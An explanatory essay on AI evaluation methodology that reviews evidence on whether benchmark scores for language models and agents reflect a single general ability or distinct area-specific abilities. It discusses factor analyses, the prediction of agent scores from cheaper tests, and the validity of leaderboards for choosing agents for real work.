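Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explains 75% of the variance. That percentage is of the total variance, not just the variance the benchmarks have in common, so it is comparable to Zhu's 79.4%, not the 74.5%. The two results agree, but they aren't independent because both use scores from Artificial Analysis.

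A factor also describes only the tests used to compute it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a visual pattern puzzle adapted from a human intelligence test, and the models' scores on it had almost no correlation (0.09) with their averages on standard benchmarks. If a leaderboard added several such tests, the single factor might no longer be enough to summarize the scores.

Earlier studies found different numbers of factors. Zhu cites one that found three and another that found eight using a looser rule for keeping factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes a study whose hypothesis was that models have separate abilities like those in a theory of human intelligence, such as reasoning and knowledge of numbers. The study found one general factor and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

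### Predicting agent scores from cheaper tests

If general strength explains most scores, cheap tests without tools should predict how well a model does as an agent. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, tried this with 14 models. For each of four agent benchmarks, they selected 100 short questions from 19 ordinary tests and used them to predict the score of a model they had left out:

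| Agent benchmark | Average error | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions for a general assistant) | 5.77 points | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 2.09 points | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal (repairs with images) | 2.23 points | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing software tests) | 5.12 points | 0.89 | 90% |

The predictions are off by 3.80 points on average and cost less than a hundredth as much as running the agents. GAIA, the only one of the four benchmarks that resembles the areas covered here, had the largest error, at nearly 6 points. That is acceptable for checking a model during training, but too large for choosing between two agents 3 points apart. The predictions for SWE-bench Verified had the smallest error but ranked the models least accurately, probably because the models' scores were close together.

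Questions can predict agent scores well without requiring the same abilities as the agent tasks. SWE-bench Verified contains only text, yet of the 100 questions that best predicted scores on it, 65 test image understanding. Song and colleagues explain that these questions separate strong models from weak ones especially well. They may therefore measure general strength, much as a vocabulary test could predict children's running speed because both improve with age.

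The choice of individual questions probably matters too. *APTBench* (2025) found that total scores on three ordinary benchmarks were poor predictors of agent performance on τ²-bench and Terminal-Bench. Many models had nearly the same totals on the ordinary benchmarks, so those totals gave little basis for predicting differences in agent performance.

### Evidence from agent tasks

No known study analyses search, personal life, application and finance tasks together to see whether they measure different abilities. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates the difficulty of individual agent tasks, but only for coding.

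The closest study, by Hardy and colleagues, analyzed nine benchmarks task by task. The benchmarks cover web browsing, general assistance, airline customer service, science and code, but not finance. They estimated that spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one would raise the reliability of a general ranking of models from 0.44 to 0.75.

This suggests that models have both a general ability and specialised ones. Without lasting general differences between models, the ranking would measure nothing. In their formula, spreading tasks over more benchmarks helps only if models have strengths specific to certain benchmarks, which then average out. Those strengths are noise in a general ranking, but a buyer with one kind of task may want to know about them. They could come from the subject, the task format or the match between model and harness.

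A direct test would give the same agents many tasks from each area, with the same harness and scoring rule, and split each area's tasks randomly into halves. Two halves of the search tasks won't correlate perfectly, because chance affects both. The correlation between areas has to be judged against that limit:

correlation between abilities = r(search, finance) / √(r(search, search) × r(finance, finance))

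Suppose scores on the two halves of each area's tasks correlate at 0.80, and scores on a search half and a finance half correlate at 0.60. The estimated correlation between the two abilities is then 0.60/0.80, or 0.75, so they are related but distinct. If the correlation across areas were also 0.80, the estimate would be 1, and separate search and finance scores would rank the agents differently only by chance. The agents should all come from the same few months so that differences in release date don't produce the result.

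### One index or several columns

There is a strong case for using a single index to rank models in general. In Zhu's data, a plain average of eleven benchmarks explained over three quarters of the variation in scores on a work benchmark that wasn't part of the average. An index also draws on more tasks than any one column, so chance affects it less. Someone tracking AI progress from year to year would lose little by ignoring the columns.

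The separate area scores matter more to a buyer with a shortlist of similarly strong models. Suppose a finance score is the sum of an agent's overall strength and a separate strength in finance. Among all models, overall strength has a standard deviation of 10 points and finance strength has one of 4. Overall strength then explains 10² / (10² + 4²), or 86%, of the variance in finance scores. If the standard deviation of overall strength is only 3 points on the shortlist and that of finance strength is still 4, overall strength explains 3² / (3² + 4²), or 36%, and finance strength explains the other 64%.

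Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, cite evidence that agent rankings change between tests. In *General Agent Evaluation*, rank correlations between six agent benchmarks ranged from 0.32 to 0.85. A second benchmark adds little information when the correlation is 0.85, but at 0.32 one ranking poorly predicts the other. Benchmarks differ in format and scoring as well as in subject, so a low correlation doesn't prove that subjects require different abilities.

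An average can also hide an agent's most important weakness. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) distinguishes tasks where one ability can make up for another from tasks where the weakest ability limits performance. An agent that finds the right invoice 95% of the time and pays it correctly 60% of the time averages 77.5% but completes the whole job only about 57% of the time.

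### Whether a score predicts real work

All the evidence so far compares benchmarks with other benchmarks. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tried to get closer to office work with tasks on files, text, spreadsheets and databases. The tasks change their details each time, so models can't memorise the answers. These are the five models whose ranks differed most from their ranks on the phone-company tasks of τ²-Bench:

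| Model | τ²-Bench phone tasks | Roig's office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, without reasoning | 32% | 58.7% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 31% | 58.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 74.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15% | 73.4% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct 2507 | 10% | 69.6% |

Across all 18 models with scores on both tests, the rank correlation is about 0.06, so scores on the phone tasks barely predicted scores on the office tasks. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The models are also old and mostly of modest ability, so the correlation may differ for newer ones.

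Some of the mismatch comes from specific failures. On the spreadsheet tasks, Qwen3 14B succeeded in 1 of 720 attempts without reasoning and 335 with it, while Llama 4 Maverick succeeded in 387. With reasoning, Qwen3 14B's score on the phone tasks rose only from 32% to 35%. A company that works with spreadsheets would have learned far more from the spreadsheet results than from the phone results.

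In Roig's study, model rankings on standard benchmarks did not carry over to the office tasks. Roig concludes that standard benchmarks are unreliable guides to practical agent work, but the office tasks are also an artificial benchmark, made by Roig's employer, Kamiwaza AI. The study does not establish which of the two, if either, predicts how agents perform in a real office.

Even new tasks of the same kind can change a ranking. Patel and colleagues describe a competition for industrial maintenance agents with 149 teams. For 20 teams on planning, the public ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with the ranking on hidden tasks. For 13 teams on carrying out the work, the correlation was −0.13, with an interval from −0.64 to 0.45, which is too wide to conclude much from. Patel and colleagues propose judging a leaderboard by how well its ranking predicts the ranking on tasks outside it.

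More realistic tasks don't settle the question either. For *WorkWorlds* (2026), two experts separately built a working environment for the same task. Switching between their versions changed an agent's pass rate by 6.6 points on average, a third of the gap between the strongest and weakest agents.

Evidence that an area score predicts real work has to come from the work itself. A company could assign its incoming search and finance requests to different agents at random, so that no agent gets the easier ones. It would then have to measure more than whether the agent finished. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists costs that benchmarks leave out, including setup, supervision, corrections and the harm from errors. The results might correlate with the benchmark scores like this:

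| Benchmark score | Results in real search work | Results in real finance work |
|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Search score | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Finance score | 0.60 | 0.85 |

These invented figures would justify separate columns, because each area score predicts its own kind of work better than the index does and better than it predicts the other kind. If every figure were 0.75, the columns would predict real work, but no better than the index. If the finance score's correlation with real finance work were near zero, the score would be useless for choosing a finance agent, even if it formed a distinct factor.

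Such a study would need many agents. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.92, so a study that size couldn't distinguish any of the figures in the table from one another. With 50, the interval is still 0.52 to 0.82. Few companies could try 50 agents on real requests, so several would have to measure results in the same way and pool them.
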